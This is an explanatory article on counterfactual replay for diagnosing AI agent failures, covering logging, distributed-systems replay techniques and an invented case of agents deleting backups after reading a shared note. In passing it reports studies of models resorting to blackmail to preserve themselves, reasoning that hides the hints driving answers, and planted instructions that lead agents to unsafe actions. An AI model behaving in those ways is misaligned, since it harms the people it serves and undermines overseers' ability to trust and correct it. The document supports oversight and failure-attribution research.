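# Counterfactual replay of AI agent episodes when model inference does not repeat exactly

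## What counterfactual replay tests

Counterfactual replay tests whether something an AI agent read caused its behavior. An investigator uses the log of a finished run to restore the agent and its environment to a point before it read the suspected text, removes that text, and lets the agent continue. If the agent misbehaves about as often without the text as with it, the text probably made little difference. The method combines recording and rerunning executions, which engineers do to debug distributed systems, with the experimental practice of changing one thing while holding the rest constant. Language models complicate both practices because the same model may answer the same request differently the second time.

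### The parts of an agent

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or short pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities for the next token. The program around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the sequence and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws a token other than the top-scoring one. At temperature T, a token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If there were only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1, the program would draw the first 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the program picks the token with the highest score.

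Hosted models often don't repeat their outputs exactly, even at temperature 0, partly because of rounding in floating-point arithmetic. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, adds that some current models may not accept a temperature setting at all.

An agent is a language model that an ordinary program has connected to tools, which are functions that read a file, run a command or query a database. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that gives the tool's name and arguments. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the context, which is everything the model receives with a request, including its standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the messages so far. The program then sends the updated context to the model, which writes its next step. This loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the program stops it.

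Each new request therefore includes the earlier text again, as Liu and Li (2026) observe of coding agents in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*. A sentence that the agent read at step 5 is still in the model's input at step 40, unless the program has trimmed it, so it can affect the agent's behavior many steps later.

An episode is one run of an agent on a task, from its first instruction to its last action. An episode's trajectory is the logged sequence of what the agent read, wrote and did.

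### Twelve agents, an alert and a notes file

The following example is invented and is used throughout. Twelve copies of one model maintain servers, each in its own episode. All twelve receive the alert "disk almost full", and all can read a notes file in which agent 3 has written that old backups are safe to clear. Nine of them delete backups that they should have kept. Agent 7 is one of the nine, and its trajectory shows that it received the alert, read the notes file, and then deleted the backups.

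The alert and the note are both shared inputs, meaning texts that more than one agent could read. They suggest different explanations for why agent 7 deleted the backups. One is contagion, in which an agent's output causes similar behavior in another agent that reads it. In this case, agent 3's note led agent 7 to delete the backups. The other is a common cause, in which the alert influenced each agent separately and agent 7 would have deleted the backups even if agent 3 had written nothing.

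The two explanations also call for different repairs. If the note caused the deletion, the operator should look at who may write to the file and how much agents trust it. If the alert caused it, cleaning up the notes file won't prevent another deletion the next time the disk fills up. Both can also be true, since an agent might look for space because of the alert and use the note to find some. Finding the cause for agent 7 also doesn't establish the cause for the other eight agents.

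Counting the agents doesn't help much here, because all twelve received the alert and had access to the note, so there is no agent that lacked either one to compare against. If the three that kept their backups had never opened the notes file, the case for contagion would look stronger, but an agent already inclined to clear space may also be more likely to check the notes.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) encountered this problem on a large scale in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They used a public collection of 24,000 agent trajectories to ask which channel delivers the planted instructions that agents turn into unsafe actions. Responses from services accounted for 84.9% of the successful attacks, but that channel also delivered the attack in 84.6% of the labeled tasks. After adjustment for type of attack and type of risk, the odds ratio was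 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data were not enough to show whether one channel was more dangerous than the other.

### Why the transcript does not decide it

A reason that a model writes down may have no effect on what it does. Suppose that agent 7, just before deleting, wrote that old backups are safe to clear according to the notes file. Most readers would accept that as the explanation for the deletion, even though the agent might have done the same without it.

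In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this on a scenario in which models resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. For each of four models, they collected 20 written chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail and regenerated the rest of the chain 100 times from each sentence. Sentences declaring that the model's own survival came first were easy to remove, and chains without them ended in blackmail about as often as before. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. Like the survival sentences, Agent 7's mention of the note could be a justification for something it was going to do anyway.

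A text can also sway the agent without the agent ever mentioning it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint attached, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. They picked 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they also picked a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they placed the opening sentences of that chain under the same question *without* the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. A reader would therefore probably not find a particular place in such a chain where the hint took effect.

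How much a log shows also depends on which text the system kept. Many models write private reasoning before the visible answer, and *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and 0.0% of its answers. The reasoning can also omit what drove the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic study in which reasoning models disclosed this as little as 25% of the time for some types of hint.

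Written reasoning can still affect what an agent does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) compared paired histories in which an agent had to decide whether to move a log file, and the two histories differed in whether the file was locked. With its own reasoning, the model Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37. When it was given the reasoning it had written for the opposite version, it moved the locked file in 39 pairs and the unlocked file in 4. But an investigator reading a single trajectory may not be able to tell whether the reasoning affected the action, because the text can look the same either way.

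The usual test of how well language models diagnose failed trajectories is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failures of multi-agent systems in which human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step. The best method at the time picked the right step in about 14% of cases. People still quote that figure, but newer methods have surpassed it. Early in 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, reported 29.31% on the benchmark's hand-crafted systems and 52.00% on its automatically generated ones. In October, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, reran the original judging methods with three newer models and got between 14.7% and 37.5%. Their own method, which first maps which earlier steps each step used, found the marked step in 52.7% of cases and the responsible agent in 72.3%.

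One reason for the misses is that the consequences of a mistake are easier to notice than the mistake itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode in which a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spends its remaining steps failing to recover. The failed recovery attempts look worse than the click, and a judge that scores each step separately tends to blame them.

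A serious objection to reading much into these scores is that experts also disagree about which step is at fault. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) reports that three screened experts who independently annotated 289 logs disagreed about the step in up to about 60% of cases. A benchmark with one right answer per log will therefore mark sensible judgments as wrong. This objection seems right, and it is a fair defense of the judges, but it is a weaker defense of the transcript as evidence. Some of the disagreement is about what the agent *ought* to have done, which no experiment would resolve. Still, if competent people who can see the whole log name different steps, the log alone does not determine the answer.

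Scores are higher when the experimenters inserted the error themselves and so know where it is. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor benchmark, contains 12,326 failures, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting a single error. On 300 of its text trajectories, Deng and colleagues' method found the erroneous step in 80.3% of cases, perhaps because an injected error stands out more than one the agent makes itself.

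These benchmarks ask for the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Even a perfect score would not settle agent 7's case, because a judge could correctly identify the deletion command without determining whether agent 7 would have issued it without the note. The definition of the decisive step also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which a judge that only reads the episode has to infer. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a claim about what would have happened needs a counterfactual that someone has actually run, or at least a method validated against such runs.

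### The procedure

In agent 7's case the work goes in this order.

1. The system records the episode while it happens: what the model received and wrote, what the tools returned, and the condition of the files and services around it.
2. The investigator restores the episode at the fork point, here the moment before agent 7 reads the notes file. This means putting back the environment state (files, databases and services as the agent found them) and the process state, which is what the running program holds outside those files, such as its position in a stream of random numbers.
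3. The investigator checks the restoration by running it unedited and measuring how often it agrees with the original run or with a separate reference run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call the measured rate a replay certificate. None of the earlier replay methods they examined reported one.
4. The investigator removes agent 3's sentence from the notes file and leaves everything else alone, including the alert.
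5. The agent continues from the fork point many times with the sentence removed (the edited arm) and many times with it in place (the unedited arm).
6. The investigator compares how often the backups get deleted in the two arms.

The unedited arm is needed because the log records only one sample of what agent 7 does with the note in place. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReCast* that chance in the agents' decisions can produce substantially different traces from the same system on the same task. If a single edited run ends with the backups intact, the cause may be the missing note or chance. Both arms contain the alert, so the edited arm shows the alert's effect without agent 3's note. If deletions occur at nearly the same rate in both arms, that would favor the alert as the common cause. If they mostly disappear in the edited arm, the note mattered to agent 7.

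"Replay" can mean either playback or re-execution, and only re-execution can produce this comparison. Playback feeds the recorded model outputs and tool results back in order, without calling the model. It reproduces agent 7's deletion every time because the deletion is in the recording, which makes it useful for getting back to the fork point. It cannot go past an edit, because no recording exists of what agent 7 would have written after reading a notes file without that sentence. From there the investigator has to re-execute, calling the model and the tools again so that new outputs can occur.

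### This run, or runs like it

"Did the note cause the deletion?" can mean two things. The pathwise question is whether this particular run would have gone differently without the note. The distributional question is how much the note changes the probability of deletion from the fork point on. A good answer to the distributional question can leave the pathwise one unanswered.

In a made-up example, Agent 7 deletes the backups in 80 of 100 continuations with the note and in 50 of 100 without it. The distributional answer is that the note adds 30 percentage points to the deletion rate. Now suppose the continuations came in pairs, with the same random draws in both members of a pair. Of the 80 pairs where the agent deleted the backups with the note, it would have refrained without the note in at least 30, because only 50 runs without the note ended in deletion. It would have refrained in at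 most 50, because only 50 runs without the note left the backups intact. So the chance that the note was necessary to a given deletion is between 37.5% and 62.5%. More continuations of the same sort would estimate the ends of that range more precisely but would not narrow it.

To say more about the one run that happened, the investigator must also hold the random draws fixed. For such a pathwise claim, Pakhomov and Nijkamp require unedited continuations to be bit-for-bit identical under the same draws. For a distributional claim, they require only repeated continuations and a comparison with a suitable control. They warn that the pathwise approach may be unavailable for hosted models.

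Better engineering would not entirely remove another difficulty. Removing the note shifts the model's probabilities, and the two texts soon diverge, so it becomes unclear what "the same luck" means forty tokens later. Shah leaves open how to share random numbers across diverging contexts. Until someone settles that, an investigator can usually hope to learn how much the note raised the odds of deletion, but can learn only within limits whether agent 7 would have left the backups alone that day without it.

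## How distributed systems record and replay executions

Engineers developed record and replay to debug programs that behave differently from one run to the next. Programmers usually find a bug by rerunning the program with extra print statements until the fault recurs. This often fails for systems made up of several processes, which are programs that run at the same time and exchange messages or share memory, because the result can depend on which message arrives first. A recorder therefore logs certain events during the original run, and a replayer supplies the logged values at the same points in a second run.

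The log only needs to record nondeterministic events, meaning those whose outcomes the program's state doesn't determine, such as clock readings, message arrivals and timer interrupts. Given the same memory and the same instruction, a processor nearly always does the same thing, so the replayer can let the program run on its own between these events.

### A log for two processes

Suppose that a monitor process measures how full a disk is and sends the figure to a reporter process. The reporter keeps the latest figure it has received, and when its timer fires, it writes that figure to a status file. In one run the monitor measures twice, and the timer fires between the arrivals of the two messages. The log looks like this:

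| Entry | Process | Event | Logged information |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Monitor | Reads disk usage | 91% |
| M2 | Monitor | Reads disk usage | 88% |
| R1 | Reporter | Receives message 1 | "91%" |
| R2 | Reporter | Timer fires | After R1, before message 2 |
| R3 | Reporter | Receives message 2 | "88%" |

The status file now contains 91%. If the timer had fired a moment later, it would contain 88%. A replay goes as follows.

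1. The replayer starts both processes from their original state.
2. When the monitor tries to read the disk usage, the replayer returns 91% from entry M1 without touching the disk. The monitor composes its message from that figure and sends it. Its second reading works the same way, with 88% from M2.
3. The replayer delivers message 1, and the reporter stores 91%.
4. The replayer fires the timer, holding back message 2 even if the monitor has already sent it. The reporter writes 91% to the status file.
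5. The replayer delivers message 2, and the reporter stores 88%.

The log doesn't record how the monitor composed its messages or how the reporter wrote to the file, because the processes repeat that work during the replay. The file can serve as a check on the log. If it contains 88% after the replay, the log is missing something that affected the result.

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes such a run as a sequence of state intervals. Each interval starts with a nondeterministic event and is deterministic from then on. Replay relies on the piecewise-deterministic assumption that the system can identify every nondeterministic event and log enough information to repeat it, which the survey calls the event's determinant. The assumption can fail in practice because a system logs only some kinds of event. For example,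 a recorder that logged messages but not timers would have entries R1 and R3 but not R2, so its replay could put either figure in the status file.

The survey is about recovering from crashes. Each process periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of its state. After a crash, it restarts from a checkpoint and replays the log to return to where it was. Some systems make the program wait until a log entry is safely stored before the event's effects become visible outside the system. Others let the program continue while entries are still being written, which is faster but complicates recovery. An agent's model calls usually take much longer than a write to disk, so waiting would slow the agent very little.

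Recovery also has to account for actions that cannot be undone, such as a cash machine paying out money. The restored processes must be consistent with each other, which means that if one has received a message, the sender must have sent it. A sent message need not have been received, because it may still be on its way or, on an unreliable network, lost. By this standard, removing agent 3's note before agent 7 reads it leaves a consistent state, much like a lost message. Rolling agent 3 back to before it wrote the note would leave an inconsistent state if agent 7 had already read it.

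### Logging the order without the contents

Entries R1 and R3 contain figures that the monitor recomputes during replay. If the replayer reruns both processes, those entries could leave out the figures and record only the order of events. *Debugging Parallel Programs with Instant Replay* (LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey, 1987) describes a system based on this observation.

Instant Replay gives every shared object, such as a message queue or a region of memory, a version number that goes up by one with each write. When a process reads the object, it adds the current version number to its own list. During replay, the process waits to read the object until the object reaches the version it recorded for that read. Before writing, a process waits until the current version has had as many readers as in the original run.

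LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey tried this on a machine with 128 processors. One of their test programs searched for a knight's tour, a path on which a chess knight visits every square of the board once. Three runs on 16 processors found three different tours of a five-by-five board, in 18, 38 and 52 seconds, and produced logs of 12, 36 and 60 kilobytes. Replay times were within 5% of the recorded runs' times. They could not measure how much recording slowed the search, because the program's running time varied too much between runs.

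This saving is possible only when each process recomputes its messages exactly. Agent 3 might word its note differently if run again, or not write one at all. A log of agents therefore has to contain the text, because the order in which they read and wrote would not be enough to reproduce what agent 7 read.

### Recording a machine or a program

ReVirt, a system from 2002, used record and replay to investigate break-ins. It runs an entire operating system inside a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. It keeps the log outside that machine, where an intruder who controls the operating system cannot easily alter it. The log contains input from the keyboard, network and clock, and the exact instruction at which each interrupt arrived. An investigator can use it to replay an attack instruction by instruction. Logging slowed the test workloads by at most 8%, in addition to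 the slowdown from the virtual machine itself.

Recording a whole machine is cumbersome when the user only cares about one program. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a recorder for ordinary Linux programs that began at Mozilla. It logs what crosses the boundary between a group of processes and the rest of the system. Most of the log consists of the results of system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to read a file. The rest is mainly the timing of signals and of switches between threads, the parts of a program that can run in parallel.

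To mark a moment, rr uses the contents of the processor's registers, which hold the values it is working on, and a count of the conditional branches the program has completed. According to O'Callahan and colleagues, that count was the only one on Intel's processors that came out the same every time. The time of day wouldn't work, because a replay doesn't run at the same speed as the original.

To prevent two threads from racing to change the same memory, rr runs only one thread at a time. This adds little running time to programs that do little in parallel. Recording made four of the five test workloads take between 1.49 and 1.79 times as long, but a software build with eight parallel jobs took 7.85 times as long. Even without recording, confining that build to one processor core made it take 3.36 times as long.

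O'Callahan and colleagues found that a small error in the replayed state may have no visible effect until much later. They therefore put many consistency checks into rr and left most of them on in the released version.

### When only the output has to match

Replay is harder when threads run in parallel than when they run one at a time, because logging every access to shared memory adds a lot of overhead and omitting any access can change the result. In the blog post *A Couple Of Papers About Commodity Multicore Record And Replay*, O'Callahan (2017) called efficient replay of parallel programs "a holy-grail research problem". Some researchers responded by relaxing the requirements for replay.

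In 2009 Altekar and Stoica presented ODR, which aims at output determinism, meaning that the replay must produce the same output as the original run but may execute differently. ODR doesn't log the outcomes of races between threads. It searches afterwards for an execution that fits what it did log, which lowers the overhead of recording but can make replay much slower.

Two runs can produce the same output for different reasons. Suppose a faulty program adds 2 and 2 and prints 5. If the recorder kept only the output, the replay could add 1 and 4 instead, and a programmer would find nothing wrong with it. In 2011 Zamfir, Altekar and colleagues proposed debug determinism as a better target. It requires the replay to reproduce the failure and its root cause but allows other differences.

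Agents can have the same problem. A restored agent 7 might delete the backups because of the alert, even though it relied on the note in the original run. Shah's tool reports how often replayed actions match the recorded ones, and such a rate would count this run as a match. Agreement on the action is still worth measuring, but it is closer to output determinism than to debug determinism.

### Replay after a change

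All of these systems try to repeat a run without altering it. To test whether a note mattered, an investigator has to change the run, which can make parts of the log wrong or incomplete.

In the two-process example, suppose someone edits entry M1 so that the monitor reads 70% instead of 91%. The monitor then sends "70%", but R1 still contains "91%". If the replayer delivers the logged message, the edit never reaches the reporter and the status file still shows 91%. If it delivers the new message, it has to ignore R1.

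Suppose the reporter's code also measures the disk's temperature whenever usage is below 80%. The original run never took that path, so the log contains no temperature. Entry M2 may still be usable, as long as nothing the processes did differently has changed how full the disk is.

ReVirt has a similar limit. An investigator can stop a replay and type new commands into the restored machine, which then continues live. The replay cannot resume after that, because the logged instruction counts no longer match the altered state.

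Retro, a system for repairing a computer after a break-in, deals with the limit by running the affected programs again. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, designed it to remove an attacker's action and everything that followed from it, while keeping the work of legitimate users. During normal operation, Retro logs which process read or changed which file and takes periodic checkpoints of the file system. Once the administrator has identified the attacker's action, the repair goes in this order:

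1. Retro rolls back the files that the action changed and replaces the action with one that does nothing.
2. It uses the log to find later actions whose inputs may now be different.
3. It rolls back the files that those actions depend on and runs the actions again with the corrected inputs.
4. It repeats this for anything that the rerun actions may have influenced.

Retro doesn't rerun an action if the part of its input that it depends on has not changed. In Kim and colleagues' example, an attacker adds an account to the password file, and a user, Alice, later logs in. The login program reads the altered file, but Retro doesn't need to rerun it if it uses only Alice's entry and the attacker didn't change that entry.

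Effects outside the computer are harder to repair. If a user's terminal would have shown something different, Retro sends the user the difference. If a rerun program needs a network connection that no longer exists, Retro pauses and prompts the administrator to decide what to do. Retro repaired six of ten test scenarios without help. In two others the user had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and in the last two the user had to redo some operations by hand. The logging slowed a website for submitting conference papers by 35% and produced 4 gigabytes of logs a day. Under the most demanding workloads, the slowdown was 89% to 127%.

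Retro works on a single computer. In *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich describe an early prototype that extends Retro's approach to intrusions that spread between machines. Such intrusions resemble the contagion hypothesis about the notes file, in which a piece of advice spreads.

Retro replaces the attacker's action with one that does nothing, much as an investigator does in the edited arm. Its purpose is different, because it needs one acceptable repaired state, which a single rerun of an ordinary program will usually provide. A single rerun of an agent is one draw from many possible continuations.

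### Replay of a modified program

Viennot, Nair and Nieh (2013) present Dora in *Transparent Mutable Replay for Multicore Debugging and Patch Validation*. Dora replays a log with a modified version of the program that produced it. A developer can use it, for example, to see whether a patch would have stopped a recorded attack. The three researchers define a mutable replay as a run of the modified program that differs from the recorded run only because of the modification. An investigator with a pathwise question edits the input instead of the program, and likewise wants a run that differs from the original only because the note is gone.

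In the simplest example given for Dora, the original program prints the current time and the modified program writes it to a file. The log contains a clock reading but no record of opening the file, so Dora aims to return the recorded time and has to open the file itself.

In larger programs it can be unclear which log entries still apply. When the modified program makes an unexpected call, the call may be new, or it may have come early because the developer deleted the code before it. Dora searches for the run that differs least from the log by a numerical measure, trying the most promising possibility first.

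No system can always find the closest run. The modified program might contain an endless loop, and no general method can detect all of those. Even without an endless loop, there can be far too many possible runs to search. If the modification adds one instruction that reads n bytes of input, the number of possible results grows exponentially with n, and the log doesn't show which of them the program would have received.

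Viennot and colleagues defend Dora on the grounds that most bug fixes are small and leave a program's core behavior unchanged. They report that it handled more than thirty different changes to real applications, with a recording overhead below 10%. This is good evidence that the approach works for patches, but weaker evidence that it would work for edits to an agent's context, where changing one sentence may alter everything the agent writes afterwards.

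### The model call as a logged event

Shah applies rr's approach to agents by treating the model call as the one irreducible nondeterministic input. During replay, the log supplies the model's replies, and the program around the model, which is mostly ordinary code, runs again. The model call can be the only such input in Shah's demonstrations because their mocked tools return reproducible results. With real tools, the log also has to contain the tool results, any clock readings and whatever other agents wrote.

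Agent 7's log might therefore include a model reply that requests the notes file, then the file's text, then a second model reply with the command that deletes the backups. If the investigator removes agent 3's sentence from the file's text, the next request to the model contains a context that the model never received in the original run, so the second reply in the log is not a response to that request.

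Giving the agent the old reply after the edit, however small the edit is, would assume that this sentence made no difference. Every edited run would then end in the deletion, even if the note had been the whole cause. The model's reply may depend on every part of the context, and the experiment is meant to find out how much it depends on this sentence. Dora can reasonably reuse a clock reading in much the same way, because the time of day doesn't depend on whether the program prints it or saves it.

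The one exception is when another copy of the same model received agent 7's exact request without the sentence. That copy's reply is a valid sample of what agent 7 might have written. Such matches are probably rare, because each request includes the agent's own earlier steps.

Retro can stop rerunning a process once its state has converged with the original execution. But Agent 7's later requests will normally still contain the edited passage, so they differ from the recorded ones even if the agent writes the same words as before. The investigator therefore can't go back to using the log and has to call the model again at every step from the edit onward.

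Recorded tool results may remain valid for longer. If agent 7 checks disk usage with the same command as before and has not yet done anything differently, the recorded figure is probably still right. Once the agent moves a file that it left alone in the original run, the recorded figure may be wrong, and it is safer to run the tool.

An agent that continues a run in a new direction needs a real environment for its tools to act on. During replay, rr doesn't open files or operate on them. It only writes the recorded results into the program's memory, which is enough to repeat a run but not to continue it differently. Dora carries out system calls during replay, partly so that a process can switch from the log to live execution. An agent that reaches the fork point by playback alone has the right context, but its files and databases are still as they were when playback began, so the investigator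 has to restore them to their state at the fork point before the agent continues.

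## Which records of an episode make replay possible

Before anything goes wrong, the operator has to decide what to record. By the time someone notices the missing backups, agent 7 has changed the disk, other agents may have added to the notes file, and the program that ran agent 7 has exited. An investigator can restore only what the system saved.

### The model call

The most important record is the exact request that the program sent to the model. A readable transcript may not match it, because the program may have trimmed old messages, shortened a tool result or inserted a reminder. An agent's instructions can also come from the benchmark, the surrounding program and the model provider, which can make it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*). Without the request, the investigator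 can't give the model the same input again or be sure that agent 3's sentence was still in the context when agent 7 acted.

The request includes the system prompt, which gives the agent its standing instructions, and the tool schemas, which describe its tools. Loggers tend to leave these out because they are long and rarely change. If agent 7's system prompt told it to keep the disk below 90% full, deletions might be rarer in both arms of a rerun without that line. The log should contain the text itself, since a reference to it can stop working. For example, OpenAI has set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for a feature that lets developers store prompts on its servers and reuse them. After that, a log that contains only a stored prompt's identifier could become useless.

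Where possible, the log should also contain the request as token IDs, the numbers that stand for the tokens, because the same text can correspond to more than one sequence of tokens. A model might write "backups" as two tokens, "back" and "ups", while the software that converts text into tokens encodes it as one. A replay from the logged text would then give the model a different input, even though the text is identical. This matters less if the agent's program resends the whole history as text at every step, because the server converted that text afresh in the original run too. It matters more if the server kept the tokens between steps, or if the investigator wants to restart in the middle of a reply.

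The record should also include the model's exact version and, if the operator can find it out, the version of the serving software. A general name such as "gpt-5" may later refer to a different model. If the investigator reruns agent 7 on a newer model, the result applies to that model, which may rely on notes files more or less than the old one did.

The sampling settings are the temperature, any other limits on which tokens the program may draw, and the seed, a number that sets the starting point of the random draws. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends recording both the settings the developer requested and those the program sent, which may differ. It also cautions that a seed doesn't guarantee repetition on a remote service or a local machine. A missing seed therefore often matters little, but a missing temperature matters more because the deletion rates in both arms may depend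 on it.

The log also needs the model's full output, including any reasoning. Playback can usually do without the reasoning, because the program acts on the tool calls, but rebuilding a later request may require it. In cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the program sent earlier messages back to the model but left out the reasoning. Another program might send the reasoning back too, or the provider might keep it on its own servers between calls. In either case, a log without the reasoning would lack part of what the model received next. A summary can't replace the reasoning, because the model didn't receive that summary in the original episode.

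Finally, for each tool call, the log should contain the tool's name and version, the arguments, the result and any error. Without the results, playback stops at the first tool call. Even with the results, an edited run may make calls that the original never made. *Replayable Financial Agents* requires an explicit rule for these calls, such as running the real tool or ending the run.

### The agent's surroundings

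Some agents have a memory, which is text that the program saves and inserts into later requests. The investigator needs the memory as it was at the fork point. If agent 7 wrote "cleared the old backups, no complaints" to its memory after that point and the restored agent read it, the replay would test a different situation.

In long episodes, the program may also replace older messages with a summary, often written by a model, when the context gets too long. The summary can restate agent 3's advice, so an investigator who removes only the original sentence may leave the advice in place. *MemGym* (2026), a set of environments for testing agents' memory, records the raw observation and the filtered context that the model received at each step, along with any model-generated summary. An investigator can compare the raw observations with the filtered contexts to find the step at which a passage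 was cut or rewritten.

Clock readings affect any decision that depends on a date. Agent 3's note is about *old* backups. If the investigation happens three weeks later and the restored agent reads the current time, a backup that was ten days old during the episode will look a month old. The agent might then delete it for a reason that didn't exist in the original run.

The largest record is the environment snapshot, a copy of the environment state at a given moment. Without one, the restored agent 7 would be working on a disk where the backups are already gone. The snapshot must also match the right point in the log. *Belayer* (2026) describes a system for recovering from crashes during agent training. The system treats a point in an episode as ready for recovery only after saving the file system and the runtime state (part of the process state) and linking both to the logged context at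 that point.

### Who wrote what the agent read

These records might be enough for an agent working alone. When agents share an input, the investigator also needs to know which version each agent read and when, who wrote that version, and what the writer had read before writing it.

A counter that goes up by one with every write, like the one in Instant Replay, is enough to identify the version. The log should still contain the text that the agent received, because a tool may return only the first hundred lines of a file. If agent 3's sentence was on line 140, agent 7 could have opened the right version without seeing that sentence.

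These records can settle some cases without a rerun. All twelve agents could read the notes file, but some may never have read it, or may have read it too late for it to affect what they did. If one of the nine deleted its backups at 14:05 and first opened the file at 14:20, reading the file did not cause that deletion. The note could have influenced that agent only indirectly, for example through a message from an agent that had read it.

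Records of what agent 3 read before writing its note can help identify other causes to test. If agent 3 wrote the note after receiving the alert, the alert may have affected agent 7 both directly and through the note. Removing the note would still test whether it affected agent 7, but agent 3 might not have written it without the alert. If agent 3 instead copied the advice from a manual that the other agents also read, the manual could be an unsuspected common cause.

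Ordinary logs often lack this information. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) observes that failures are difficult to attribute when logs record only surface interactions and not how information flowed between agents. It proposes building traceability into text generation itself. An operator who controls the notes file can more simply route every read and write through a program that logs them.

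An entry for the step at which agent 7 opened the file might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Episode and step | Agent 7, step 4 |
| Time | Request sent 14:02:31, tool result returned 14:02:37 |
| Model | Version requested, version that replied, serving software |
| Request | 6,212 token IDs, including system prompt, tool schemas and alert |
| Settings sent | Temperature 0.7, seed 4107 |
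| Reasoning | "Another agent may have dealt with this disk before." |
| Tool call | Read the notes file |
| Tool result | Full text, including "old backups are safe to clear" |
| Version read | Notes file, version 12, with hash |
| Writer | Agent 3, step 9, 13:47:05 |
| Writer's earlier reads | Alert, notes file version 11, list of backups |
| Memory and summaries | None at this step |
| Snapshot | Disk and running programs just before the tool call |

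The hash is a short code computed from the file's contents. If someone changes even one letter of the saved copy, its hash will almost certainly no longer match the recorded one. In this entry, agent 3 wrote the note after receiving the alert.

### Three levels of log

Logs can be graded by how far they let an investigator go. Each level requires the records of the one before it.

| Level | Additional records | Use in agent 7's case |
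|---|---|---|
| Playback | Model outputs and tool results in order, and the agent program with its configuration | Bring the program back to the point before it read the notes file |
| One decision | Exact request, sampling settings, and a model version that still runs | Remove the sentence from a request and sample the next reply many times |
| Whole episode | Memory, clock readings, process state and environment snapshot | Let the agent carry on until it deletes the backups or finishes |

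The "replay bundle" in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) is an example of the first level. It contains the model's requests and responses, the tool calls and their results, the order of events, a graph of which events depended on which, and the task and runtime configuration. Because it includes the requests, it may also support resampling a decision if the model is still available.

Resampling one decision takes little work because no tool has to run, but it may miss the behavior in question. After reading the notes file, agent 7 might first list the backups and only reach the deletion two steps later. The investigator could instead resample from the later request with the sentence removed, but that request would still contain what agent 7 wrote after reading the note, such as a plan to clear the old backups. Even if the deletion rate stayed the same, the note might still have caused the deletion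 through that plan.

To avoid this problem, the agent has to resume from just before it read the note, with working tools. MemGym supports this for coding tasks that run in a container, an isolated software environment. It stores the commands the agent executed, reruns them up to the fork point, then switches to live model calls and tool results. This takes less space than a snapshot, but it only works if rerunning the commands leaves the files in the same state as in the original episode.

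### What current tools and services keep

Many developers already use tracing tools, which record the calls between parts of a program. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes conventions for what these tools should record. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, tools don't record instructions, inputs or outputs by default. A tracing tool that follows this default would log that agent 7 called a certain model, how many tokens the call used, and perhaps that the agent called a file-reading tool. This log is useful for monitoring costs and errors, but it isn't enough even for playback.

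Developers can turn on the recording of messages, system instructions, tool schemas, tool arguments and tool results. A trace with all of these may be enough for playback and for resampling one decision. The conventions also have fields for temperature, seed, the model the program requested and the model that replied. They include token counts but have no field for token IDs. Tools may let users filter or truncate the recorded messages, in which case the saved request would differ from the real one. The fields don't preserve the files in the agent's environment, so continuing a whole episode requires a separate snapshot system. The conventions may also change, since TrueFoundry, a software vendor, describes them as still in development.

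The provider of a hosted model decides how long the second level, resampling, remains possible. Once the model shuts down, a log that allowed resampling allows only playback. In November 2026, OpenAI listed December 11 of that year as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, about 16 months after the date in its name. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were due to shut down on January 14, 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, but previews may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Developers may in some cases be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. An operator who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can keep a copy of the model and its serving software.

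A provider may also manage parts of the agent other than the model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in its release notes a test version of an Agents API in which OpenAI handles the session, context compaction and recovery. This saves the developer work, but the developer may then have no copy of the summaries that the model read. Before relying on such a service for anything that might need investigating, an operator should find out whether it can export the full context of each call, including reasoning and summaries. If it can't, the developer's own log may support little more than playback of the tool calls.

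### How much fuller logs help

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the missing records matter for diagnosing a failure. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs of three agent systems: two teams of agents and a single coding agent. Each trace includes the full input and output of every step, along with the system's prompts, tools and design. Three human experts marked the responsible component and the decisive step.

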